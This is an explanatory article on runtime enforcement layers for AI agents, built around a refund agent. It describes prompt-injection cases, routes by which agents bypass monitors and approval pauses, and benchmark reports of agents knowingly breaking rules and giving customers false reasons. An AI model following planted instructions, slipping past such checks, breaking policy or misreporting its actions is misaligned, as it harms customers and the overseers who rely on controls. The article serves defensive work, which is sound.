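# Runtime policy enforcement for AI applications: how production systems detect and stop abnormal execution

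## What runtime enforcement adds to testing before release

Runtime policy enforcement is the practice of checking what an AI application does while it runs and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. An AI application is a deployed product in which a model's output decides some of what the software does next. The enforcement layer is software outside the model that checks each action the application is about to take, then allows it, changes it, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval. The policy is the set of rules that define which actions the application may take and under what conditions. Monitoring a running system against a specification is an older idea than language models. Computer scientists call it runtime verification, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists several recent projects that apply it to language-model agents.

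Developers also test these applications before release. How much remains for an enforcement layer to do after testing depends mostly on how the agent works.

### The agent loop and an ordinary refund

An agent is an AI application in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action until the task ends. The model only produces text, so the software around it carries out the actions in a loop. The software sends the model the task and a history of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request that the software run a function such as a database query or a payment. The software runs the function, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call. ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example of this loop. *Think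 Before You Act* (2026) describes ReAct as interleaving the model's reasoning with actions.

After the model proposes an action, the action exists only as text for a short interval before it is carried out. During that interval it is a candidate action, and this is when an enforcement layer can stop it.

For example, a shop's customer-service agent might have six tools, which let it read tickets, look up orders, verify customers, request approval, issue refunds and send email. The shop allows refunds only to verified customers and only up to the amount paid, and it requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100. A customer writes in about a $140 coffee grinder that arrived broken. The model's first call reads the ticket, which contains an order number. The second looks up the order, which shows $140 paid and delivery six days ago. The third verifies the customer with a code sent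 to the email address on file. Because the amount is above $100, the fourth requests approval, which a supervisor grants. The fifth issues the refund, with the order number and amount as arguments, and the payment service returns a confirmation. The sixth emails the customer about the refund.

Those six steps, with their inputs and outputs, are the execution path. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define it as a finite sequence of steps, each with a type (a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent), an input and an output. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and some of its authors work for a vendor, but the definition is useful because it shows that a path belongs to one run. On the same ticket tomorrow, the agent might verify the customer first, or look up the wrong order and then the right one. Kaptein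 and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

An attacker can also use the ticket to manipulate the agent. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the order record as one stretch of text. If the complaint ends with a line claiming that the support team has already verified this customer and that the agent should refund a second order too, the model may follow that line as if the shop had written it. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user.

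In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed, and advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

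*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the planted text can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of calls, each of them ordinary. For example, reading a ticket and sending an email are both ordinary, but the agent discloses account data if it follows instructions in the ticket to include that data in the email.

### The enforcement cycle

In the fifth step, the $140 refund, an enforcement layer would intercept the call before it reaches the payment service. The layer gathers the facts that the policy refers to: which agent made the call, what the customer paid, and whether the path so far contains a successful verification and an approval. It then evaluates the rules against those facts and acts on the verdict, in this case by letting the refund go ahead. It also records the call, the facts and the verdict.

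The injected ticket goes through the same cycle. The model proposes a refund straight after reading the ticket, and the layer blocks the call because the path contains no verification. This works without detecting the injection or determining why the model proposed the refund. That is an advantage over filtering hostile text out of the input, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it, as David C notes. But the advantage holds only when the rule covers the case. A verified customer who plants text to get a refund on an undamaged grinder passes every check the shop has written.

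Kaptein and colleagues write the evaluation step as a function, π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ), where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the path so far, *s*\* the proposed step, and Σ the relevant facts about what the organisation's other agents have done. The function returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the step would violate the policy. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues require identical inputs to give identical outputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a verdict from the record. The record can also help detect attacks. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

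Kaptein and colleagues regard the timing of the check as the most important decision in building such a layer, because a check can prevent an action only if it runs first; after that, it can only detect it. If the monitor (the part of the layer that observes the path and evaluates the policy) reads the shop's logs an hour later, it can raise an alarm about a bad refund, and someone may be able to recover the money, but nobody can take back an email that contained another customer's address. Later checks are still useful because some organisations buy agents from suppliers who provide logs but no way to intercept calls.

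The earlier check has a limitation too, because a proposed step has no output yet. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to query the order database, but it can't inspect the result until the query has run. It can then add the result to the path and take it into account when the agent next tries to send something.

Blocking forbidden actions may even help the agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking raised the share of tasks completed correctly on a benchmark scored on the system's final state, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted that state and made the task unrecoverable. This probably doesn't hold everywhere. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* measured similar gates on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

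### Where testing runs out

A test runs the agent on a task the developer chose and scores what happened. When a test fails, nobody has lost money, and the developer can fix the cause instead of catching its effects one by one. Enforcement happens after release, when failures can cause real losses, and it checks the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, including sequences no tester thought of.

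However, it checks that path only against rules someone wrote. If the shop never wrote a rule against refunding the same order twice, the second refund goes through. The layer can also evaluate only the actions that pass through the points where developers have placed controls, and *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect.

Missing facts also make enforcement less effective. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built an enforcement layer that consults an organisation's records about people and documents, then simulated the effect of incomplete records. With full records, the layer caught every violation in the simulation. On average, it caught 86.8% when a random 10% of entries were removed and 62.4% when 40% were removed.

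Neither runtime enforcement nor testing before release replaces the other. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a supplement to checks before release. Those checks leave a larger gap for agents than for most software. An agent with six tools has about 60 million possible sequences of ten calls, even ignoring the arguments. Nearly all of those sequences are senseless and a working agent would never produce them, but the developer can't list the sensible ones in advance because the model picks each tool at run time based on what the previous one returned.

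*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, calls static verification "structurally inapplicable" to agents that plan as they go. Static verification means proving something about a plan before it runs, and these agents have no finished plan to check. The objection doesn't apply to testing, because a tester can run the agent and watch, but those runs show only a sample of its possible behavior.

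Adversaries make the sample less representative than its size suggests. Developers often use automated tools to generate prompt injections, but a large number of successful attacks may not mean that testing was thorough. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two such tools against the same small model. One collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. In each version's worst result, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the one trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 against the one trained on the smaller.

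The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters. The researchers tested only forty tasks, which they had picked because simple attacks already worked there, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

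The application also changes after release. The shop edits its instructions, adds a tool, or moves to a newer model because the supplier retires the old one. Wu and Gong warn that a model update can unpredictably raise or lower violation rates. Each change makes the old test results a little less relevant, and some make them worthless.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the shop runs its agent 3,000 times before release and sees no violation. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

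(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With *n* = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Hanley described it in a 1983 paper, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons who might take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* similarly warns that a drug may still cause an event that didn't occur among the patients studied.

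*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies violation rates by the volume of use to estimate how many violations to expect. At 50,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.1% means 50 expected violations a day. The true figure may well be lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean runs can't rule out 50. To bring the bound down to one violation a day, the shop would need 150,000 clean runs, and to bring it down to one a year, it would need about 55 million.

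An enforcement layer can block the violations its rules cover, however often the model attempts them. For example, if every refund call goes through the monitor, and a correct rule compares the amount with what the customer paid, an excessive refund fails whether the model proposes one a year or fifty a day.

That calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 tickets repeated 30 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the ticket, the shop has closer to 100 independent observations. The bound is then about 3%, or 1,500 violations a day. Testing with thousands of rewordings of one injection has the same problem.

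The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose the shop tested only ordinary tickets, and the agent never commits a violation on those. After release, one ticket in a hundred contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them one time in twenty (both figures are invented). That comes to 25 violations a day, which no number of tests on ordinary tickets would have revealed. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also raise the violation rate by sending it repeatedly.

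Some evidence suggests that a modest change in conditions can greatly affect how often agents break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot fully complete its task without breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim that still lacks a signature. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the task through and had the software send them back to work if they stopped early.

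These rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because every scenario deliberately sets the goal against the rule. The differences between them are more useful. A developer who tested the agent with the rule in the instruction, then deployed it with the rule in a staff handbook, would have misjudged the rate by a factor of seven. The choice of model mattered even more. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish added, the rates ran from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another.

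### Why a system prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose a policy is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before everything else the model receives. A developer might add the line "Never issue a refund to an unverified customer." Wu and Gong found that including the policy helps. They tested five models on 60 risky cases each, in which an ordinary request would lead the agent to break a company rule, for example by sharing a folder that contained a restricted file. The agents committed violations in 286 of the 300 cases without the policy in the prompt and in 122 with it.

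That is a large reduction, but violations still occurred in two cases out of five. The effect varied widely between models. One dropped to 15 violations in 60 cases, while another stayed at 51. These results partly understate what the prompt can do, because Wu and Gong gave the models the general rules but withheld particulars, such as which file was restricted, so in many cases the model could not tell that the rule applied.

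In Lee and colleagues' runs with pressure to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's context, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the results. The researchers used another language model to review a sample of the transcripts, and it classified 87 of 98 cases as ones where the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents sometimes broke a rule even when the user had stated it outright.

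Kaptein and colleagues explain why no wording would fix this. A prompt changes the probabilities of different paths, so it can make a refund without verification less likely. If the model proposes one anyway, the payment service executes it, because nothing between them checks the call against the prompt. An instruction to call a policy checker before each refund doesn't solve the problem, since the agent can skip that call too. *Think Before You Act* notes that asking the model to criticise its own plan gives it a chance to revise, but doesn't check whether a consequential call satisfies the policy before it runs.

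Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, makes the argument from a practical example in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He cites a security test in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent access to the internet, and the agent entered three real systems before it identified the mistake and stopped. He says the missing controls were all outside the model, including network isolation and an independent authorisation check before execution. His reasoning doesn't depend on his word, though he has an interest in the conclusion because his company builds controls of this kind.

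The prompt is still useful because it prevents violations that the enforcement layer would otherwise have to block, and blocking interrupts a task that someone wanted done.

### What only testing can judge

An enforcement layer can compare a refund with the price of an order, but it generally can't tell whether the agent gave the customer a correct answer. Suppose the agent's last email promises the money within two days when the bank takes ten. Every tool call was legitimate, and the shop has no rule giving the right reply to every question a customer might ask. A tester can choose a question in advance, work out the right answer and compare the agent's reply with it.

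*The Agent Knew* (2026) reproduces a transcript from *tau2-bench* in which the two kinds of fault occur together. An agent told a customer that a flight booking qualified for a full refund because the customer had made it within the last 24 hours. The booking was older than that, and the policy did not allow the cancellation, but the agent cancelled it anyway and then repeated the false reason. A rule on the age of the booking could have stopped the cancellation. To catch the false explanation, an enforcement layer would need something able to judge whether a message is true, probably a second model with errors of its own. The benchmark, which had the correct outcome on file, scored the cancellation as a failure.

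Testing also shows whether the agent is still useful with the enforcement layer on. A layer that blocks every refund prevents all refund violations, but it also blocks the legitimate refunds the agent is there to issue. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that blocking individually unsafe actions does not by itself lead to the safe completion of a task. An agent that can't issue a refund may abandon the customer or look for another way to achieve the same result. The survey therefore recommends measuring whether whole tasks finish safely, in addition to whether each action obeyed the rules. To do that, the shop has to run the agent and the enforcement layer together before release, on tasks whose correct outcome it already knows.

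## What counts as a deviation from expected behaviour

Before the shop can enforce anything, it has to decide which of the agent's actions to stop. People often call these actions abnormal, which conflates three properties. An action is forbidden if it breaks a stated rule. It is unusual if it differs from what the agent has done before. It is harmful if it leaves the shop, a customer or anyone else worse off. An action can have any one of these properties without the others.

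### Forbidden, unusual and harmful

Suppose the agent refunds $104 for a kettle that arrived broken, without the supervisor approval the shop requires for refunds above $100. The refund breaks the rule but does no harm, because the supervisor would have approved it. The shop should probably still block it, because the monitor can't distinguish it from a refund the supervisor would have refused.

An unusual action can be permitted and harmless. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken lamp but can't remember which order it was in, so the agent looks up eleven orders before it finds the right one. No earlier run involved more than three lookups, but the orders are all hers, no rule limits the number of lookups, and the refund is correct.

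Harm is harder to catch when the policy permits it and it happens often. When goods arrive damaged, the shop means to refund both the item's price and the delivery charge, but its written policy sets only a maximum refund, and the agent refunds only the item's price. Each refund obeys the policy and leaves a customer a few dollars short. Because the agent does this hundreds of times a week, a detector that looks for unusual behaviour won't flag these refunds either, and would be more likely to flag a rare refund that included the delivery charge.

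Forbidden actions can also be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Because the benchmark mainly scores the final result, the researchers used GPT-5, itself one of the three models, to search each successful run for violations, such as a skipped check or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5 flagged at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed 124. If the shop trained a detector on the successful runs of the worst of these models, the detector would treat breaking the rules as normal.

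Unusual tool sequences seem to be a better sign of failure than unusual arguments. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and scored how similar the repeated runs were, with 1 meaning identical. Tool sequences scored 0.87 on average and arguments 0.69. When tool sequences were more consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less consistent. Variation in the arguments had no significant relationship with correctness, probably because much of it was in search terms or date formats. The tasks were simple ones like finding contacts and scheduling meetings, with simulated tools, so the result for arguments doesn't carry over to one such as the amount of a refund.

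An attacker can also cause harm without making the agent do anything forbidden. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper contains a sentence claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent writes too favourable a review. Submitting a review is exactly what the agent is there to do, so a check on its tool calls finds nothing wrong. Qu and colleagues state the property that the agent has violated as

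*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where *J* is the agent's decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read, and δ any added text that doesn't change the right answer. They consider this property harder to enforce than limits on whose instructions the agent follows or where data may go, because the agent can't make the decision without reading the material.

Refund decisions may be vulnerable to something similar even without an attacker. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) gave agents the same return requests from simulated customers with different personalities. Extraverted and neurotic customers got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones, although the policy allowed the same outcomes regardless of personality.

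### Kinds of deviation

A monitor can detect a forbidden action from a single call, such as the refund agent trying to delete an order. Sometimes the tool is allowed and only an argument is wrong. *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces a tau2-bench task in which a customer who paid with a gift card returns a tablet and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, so the enforcement layer rejects the call and returns the reason to the model, which corrects the payment method and completes the return.

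Detecting a missing or misplaced step requires looking at more than one call. Under tau-bench's retail rules, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces, the agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, the agent quoted $69 for an upgrade, the customer agreed, and the agent then charged $209 without getting confirmation of the new price. The run still got full marks because the final booking was the expected one. *SOPBench* (2025) verifies the order of steps separately because an agent can guess the right decision without carrying out the checks that should lead to it.

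In a forbidden data flow, information passes between calls when it shouldn't, even though each call may be appropriate by itself. Qu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction planted in a log file makes the agent add passwords and keys from a configuration file to the report. The user asked for both the debugging and the email, but the passwords and keys should not have been in the report.

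The agent can also depart from the user's task. Suppose a customer asks when her parcel will arrive, and the agent verifies her identity and refunds the order. The refund may comply with every refund rule, but she wanted the parcel. Qu and colleagues would require every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. They make an exception when a user explicitly hands over control, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe it finds online, but only within the scope of what the user delegated.

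The eleven lookups for the lamp form a statistically unusual path. The shop can choose whether to treat such a path as a deviation. It might reasonably log the run for someone to review without stopping it.

Other deviations are visible only in a running total. The agent might repeat a failing lookup 400 times, with each attempt adding the cost of a model call. Or it might refund a $180 order in three parts of $60, which a rule that checks each refund separately would allow because each is below the $100 threshold for approval.

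Finally, the application itself may have changed since the shop approved it. Someone edits the system prompt, or a developer adds a tool that sends email without going through the enforcement layer. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a cryptographic hash of the agent's definition at approval and comparing it with the hash of the running version at the start of each task. The hash is a short code that changes if the definition does, so any legitimate change requires a new registration. A matching hash doesn't show that the approved version was safe. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on tools for agents in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability. The hash also won't reveal a change in a tool that runs on a supplier's server.

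### What information each check requires

These deviations differ in how much information a monitor needs to detect them. Kaptein and colleagues show this with eight example policies, each using some of the four inputs to their policy function: the agent's identity *A*, the path so far *P*, the proposed step *s*\* and the state shared across agents Σ.

| Policy | Condition for a violation, or score | Inputs |
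|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition no longer matches its hash | *A* |
| Documentation | The agent's record lacks a purpose, risk class or owner | *A* |
| Time restriction | The current time is outside the agent's permitted hours | *A* |
| Personal-data check | The step would access personal data and the path contains no earlier check | *P*, *s*\* |
| Approval required | A high-risk agent proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval | *A*, *P*, *s*\* |
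| Execution bounds | The score rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum | *P* |
| Data exfiltration | The score for an external message rises with the sensitivity of the data read so far | *P*, *s*\*, Σ |
| Information barrier | The agent has used data from one side of a barrier and the step involves the other side | *A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ |

The three policies that use only *A* can run once, before the task starts. The other five have to run during the task, because their results depend on what the agent has done.

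Ordinary access control, which gives each user or program a list of permitted actions, is a special case of the same function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) = 0 if the type of *s*\* is on the list for *A*, and 1 otherwise

Kaptein and colleagues say that access control usually ignores the path, the shared state and the arguments of the call. If the refund tool is on the agent's list, access control allows a refund with or without prior verification. Removing the tool from the list would block both kinds of refund.

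The monitor needs the shared state to detect violations that no single path contains. Suppose a customer reports the same broken grinder by email and by chat, and two agents handle the tickets. Each agent looks up the order before either refund has gone through, and each issues one refund. Neither path contains a duplicate, so the monitor can detect the second refund only if it records refunds across agents. It also has to update that record quickly. Kaptein and colleagues report that updates in one existing engine take time to reach every agent, so the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once.

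Some of the example policies are weaker than their names suggest. The approval policy checks that an approval appears in the path, but not what the supervisor approved. As written, it would let an approval for the $140 grinder cover a $900 refund later in the same run. The shop's rule would have to match the approval to the order and the amount. The time restriction is checked only at the start, so an agent that begins a minute before closing can keep working after hours. It also depends on the clock, which isn't among the four inputs, so an auditor would need the recorded time to reproduce the verdict.

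The graduated scores are harder to interpret. For an external message, the data-exfiltration policy divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the top of the scale. After the agent reads level 3 data on a scale of 4, every outgoing email scores 0.75, even one that just thanks the customer for waiting, but there is no evidence that three-quarters of such emails are violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Turning the scores into real probabilities would require a large set of recorded runs with the violations marked, which they say isn't yet available.

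None of the eight policies covers a departure from the customer's task or a statistically unusual path. The monitor has to interpret what the customer asked for to detect a departure, and it needs a record of earlier runs to detect an unusual path. The four inputs have no obvious place for that record, although a developer could build it into the function.

The framework is useful mainly for sorting policies by the information they need. The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence about how many violations such policies would catch. Two of its authors work at Kyvvu, whose policy engine is the reference implementation, so they have an interest in the conclusion that access control isn't enough. The refund example supports that conclusion on its own, at least for rules about earlier steps.

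### Why the expected logic is hard to state

If the shop had automated refunds as a fixed workflow, a programmer would have specified the permitted steps and transitions in advance, and anything else would be a deviation. Some agent frameworks also represent the application as an explicit graph of steps. *Agentproof* (2026) describes ways to check such graphs without running the agent, such as checking whether an approval step always comes before a sensitive tool. An agent that works from a single prompt and a set of tools has no such graph.

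Even the ordinary refund for the grinder has three correct sequences of steps. The agent has to read the ticket first and issue the refund last. In between, it can do the lookup, the verification and the approval in any order as long as the lookup comes before the approval, because the supervisor needs to see the price.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the same agent, given the same question ten times, took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, based on 8,000 runs on a question-answering benchmark. In Yagubyan's tests with more varied tools, the averages for the six models ranged from 1.6 to 3.3. Some of this variation accompanies mistakes, but a monitor that accepted only one reference sequence would probably block many correct runs too.

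The shop could try to list every acceptable path, but the people writing the list will miss some. Cao and colleagues found an example in a tau-bench task where a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a cheap airline ticket. The policy doesn't let the customer cancel, change the date or add insurance later. In one run the agent refused all three but offered to book a new flight, which the policy allows, and the customer accepted. The benchmark's designers hadn't thought of that and expected the database to stay unchanged, so a completed booking would have scored zero. The run got full marks only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer, before the agent could book the flight.

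The usual alternative is a document written in ordinary prose, which leaves some cases undecided. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline and retail policies of tau2-bench and found 17 points where a competent agent could defend more than one action. For example, the airline policy forbids changes to flights on the cheapest tickets, but it allows customers to upgrade those tickets and allows changes to flights on upgraded tickets. It doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade in order to change the flight, which would achieve what the first rule forbids. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised the tasks, they left the policy unchanged and gave opposite answers in two tasks that depend on this question.

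These gaps affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% of its runs on the rest. The other two models did only about 5 points worse on the affected tasks. Cao attributes GPT-5's larger drop to ambiguity, since difficult tasks shouldn't hurt the strongest model most. With four runs per task, each model had only 28 runs on the affected tasks.

The two gaps in the retail policy affected no tasks because the tools already resolved them. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software moves a modified order out of the "pending" status and then rejects any further change. This keeps decisions consistent, but it means whoever wrote the tool chose the interpretation, perhaps without noticing. Cao thinks the airline's rules were too intertwined to build into the tools this way, but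 cautions that comparing two policies can't separate the effect of complicated rules from that of permissive tools.

Real refund policies can also be ambiguous. Borkakoty and colleagues built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published policy, which accepts some returns only if the item is "unused". It is unclear, for example, whether shoes tried on indoors qualify. The four models they tested often reached different outcomes on identical requests, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others, which suggests that each interpreted the policy differently. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Because the requests were chosen for their ambiguity, the results don't show how often such cases arise. In such a case, the monitor has no basis for calling either a refund or a refusal a violation until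 the shop decides what "unused" means or sends the case to a person.

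## Where the enforcement layer intercepts actions

Once the shop has decided which refunds break its rules, it has to choose where in the software to check for them. An interception point is a place where the enforcement layer holds a candidate action until the monitor returns a verdict. The shop could intercept a refund when it is still text from the model, when it becomes a function call in the agent framework (the library that runs the agent loop), or when it leaves the shop's servers as an encrypted web request. The choice determines what information the monitor has and which actions can bypass it.

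### The reference monitor

Designers of operating systems faced a similar choice around 1970. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. In a report for the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass its security controls.

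The report helped make the reference monitor a standard idea in computer security. A reference monitor checks attempts by users and programs to access files and other resources. It must check every attempt, with no way to bypass it, and the programs it controls must not be able to alter it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it enforces the policy.

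*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines complete mediation as the principle that a system must check every access to every object. For an AI application, this means that every relevant action must pass the monitor before it takes effect.

Anderson thought that adding controls to a system after it had been designed was unlikely to make it secure. Developers do roughly this when they wrap a monitor around an existing agent. Anderson also doubted the value of hiring experts to break in. Every such team he knew of had succeeded, but even a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure.

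Developers of AI applications use six main interception points, listed here from the model outward.

| Interception point | What the monitor can observe | What it misses | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output checks | The user's message and the model's reply | What the tools actually do | The application's developer |
| Framework hook | The tool's name and arguments, the agent's identity and its history | Whatever a tool does after it starts, and calls made outside the framework | The application's developer, once per framework |
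| Tool gateway | Tool calls and results from any framework | Actions that reach a service by another route | The team that runs the tools |
| HTTP library | Web requests before encryption | Requests from other libraries or programs | The application's developer |
| Operating-system kernel | Processes, files and connections | The business meaning of an action, and changes inside remote services | The machine's administrator |
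| Network boundary | The destination of each connection | Actions that stay on the machine, and misuse of permitted destinations | The network or platform team |

### Checks inside the application

The checks closest to the model examine text. One filter can classify the customer's message before the model receives it, and another can check the reply before the customer sees it. A developer can also put a proxy between the application and the model provider. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that such a proxy has to reconstruct each tool call from raw traffic, and that it can't identify which agent made the call if several share a process.

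A harmful action may leave no trace in the text. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool that checked a file of code changes, as described, but also deleted a system file. A filter on the initial prompt allowed the run because the prompt contained nothing suspicious.

A framework hook is a function that the agent framework runs before each tool call. The framework waits for the hook's result before it executes the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks of this kind in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI. A prompt injection can cause the model to request a refund, but the request still goes through the hook. The hook also receives more detailed information than any other interception point, because the framework has already parsed the call and identified the agent that made it. However, every framework needs its own adapter.

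Hooks also depend on the framework to stop execution when it should. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that approval pauses often don't stop every action. Suppose the model proposes the $140 refund and, in the same turn, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund for a supervisor's approval but sends the email during the pause. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

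Khan found this behaviour in all five of the tested frameworks that offer approval before execution. In tests with real models and unmodified frameworks, an action executed despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model proposed the actions in parallel. The fault did not appear on ordinary tau-bench tasks because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass. It added about a millisecond to each change on those tasks.

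IBM's CUGA, an open-source agent for office software, combines several checks inside one application. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five checkpoints:

1. Intent Guard compares the user's request with keywords and descriptions of forbidden requests. If one matches, it ends the run before the agent starts planning.
2. Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the system prompt when a request matches a known kind of task.
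3. Tool Guide adds advice to the tools' descriptions, such as a warning that a particular service is unreliable.
4. Tool Approval scans the code that the agent has written for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, it pauses the run until a person approves, unless the developer has configured automatic approval.
5. Output Formatter puts the final answer into a template or another fixed structure.

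Only Intent Guard and Tool Approval can stop an action. Playbook and Tool Guide give the model more text to follow, so they have the same weakness as any system prompt, and Output Formatter runs after the tools have finished. IBM's demonstration shows why Intent Guard and Tool Approval should be used together. Intent Guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. When an attacker rewords a destructive request and gets past it, Tool Approval pauses the resulting code before it runs. CUGA pauses by suspending a LangGraph workflow. Khan found the fault in several frameworks, including LangGraph, so a developer would have to make sure that no other action runs in parallel with the pause.

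Shlomov and colleagues report that the five checkpoints raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 49.2% to 82.3% on 26 back-office tasks, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Much of the gain came from better guidance, such as steering the agent away from services that returned errors. The result suggests that checkpoints can make an agent more useful, but it doesn't measure how many forbidden actions they would stop.

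### Putting a gateway in front of the tools

A tool gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls, checks them and forwards the permitted ones. Agents often send these calls in a common message format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so one gateway can serve agents built on different frameworks. Like a hook, the gateway receives the tool's name and arguments in a structured form, but it has less information about the framework's state. Because it is a separate program, it can also fail while the agent is still running, and the shop has to decide what happens to refunds when it does.

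A gateway provides complete mediation only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) states this condition for a gateway called ARM, which mediates every call because, in the intended set-up, it is the only proxy between the model and the tool server. If the shop's agent also holds the password for the payment service, a script can call that service directly without going through ARM.

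Controlling the credentials is simpler for the shop than trying to find and close every such route. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) makes the target systems accept only the broker's credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) keeps the credentials in tool servers behind the gateway, and gives the agent no network route to the interface that controls those servers. If the shop's gateway holds the only key that the payment service accepts, a refund request sent by any other route fails, even if the shop didn't know the route existed.

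Some tools make web requests that never appear as tool calls. A developer can intercept these by wrapping the HTTP library, the code the application uses to send them. The monitor then receives the full request, including the address and contents, before the library encrypts it. For a refund, the contents would include the amount, although in the payment service's format instead of the shop's.

*ceLLMate* (2025) controls browser agents by checking every web request the browser sends. It checks requests because their meaning is stable, while the effect of a click depends on which button is under the pointer. The website's developers supply a map from requests to actions. Coverage is weaker in an ordinary application, where a tool can bypass the wrapper by using a different library or starting another program.

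### One refund at the framework and in the kernel

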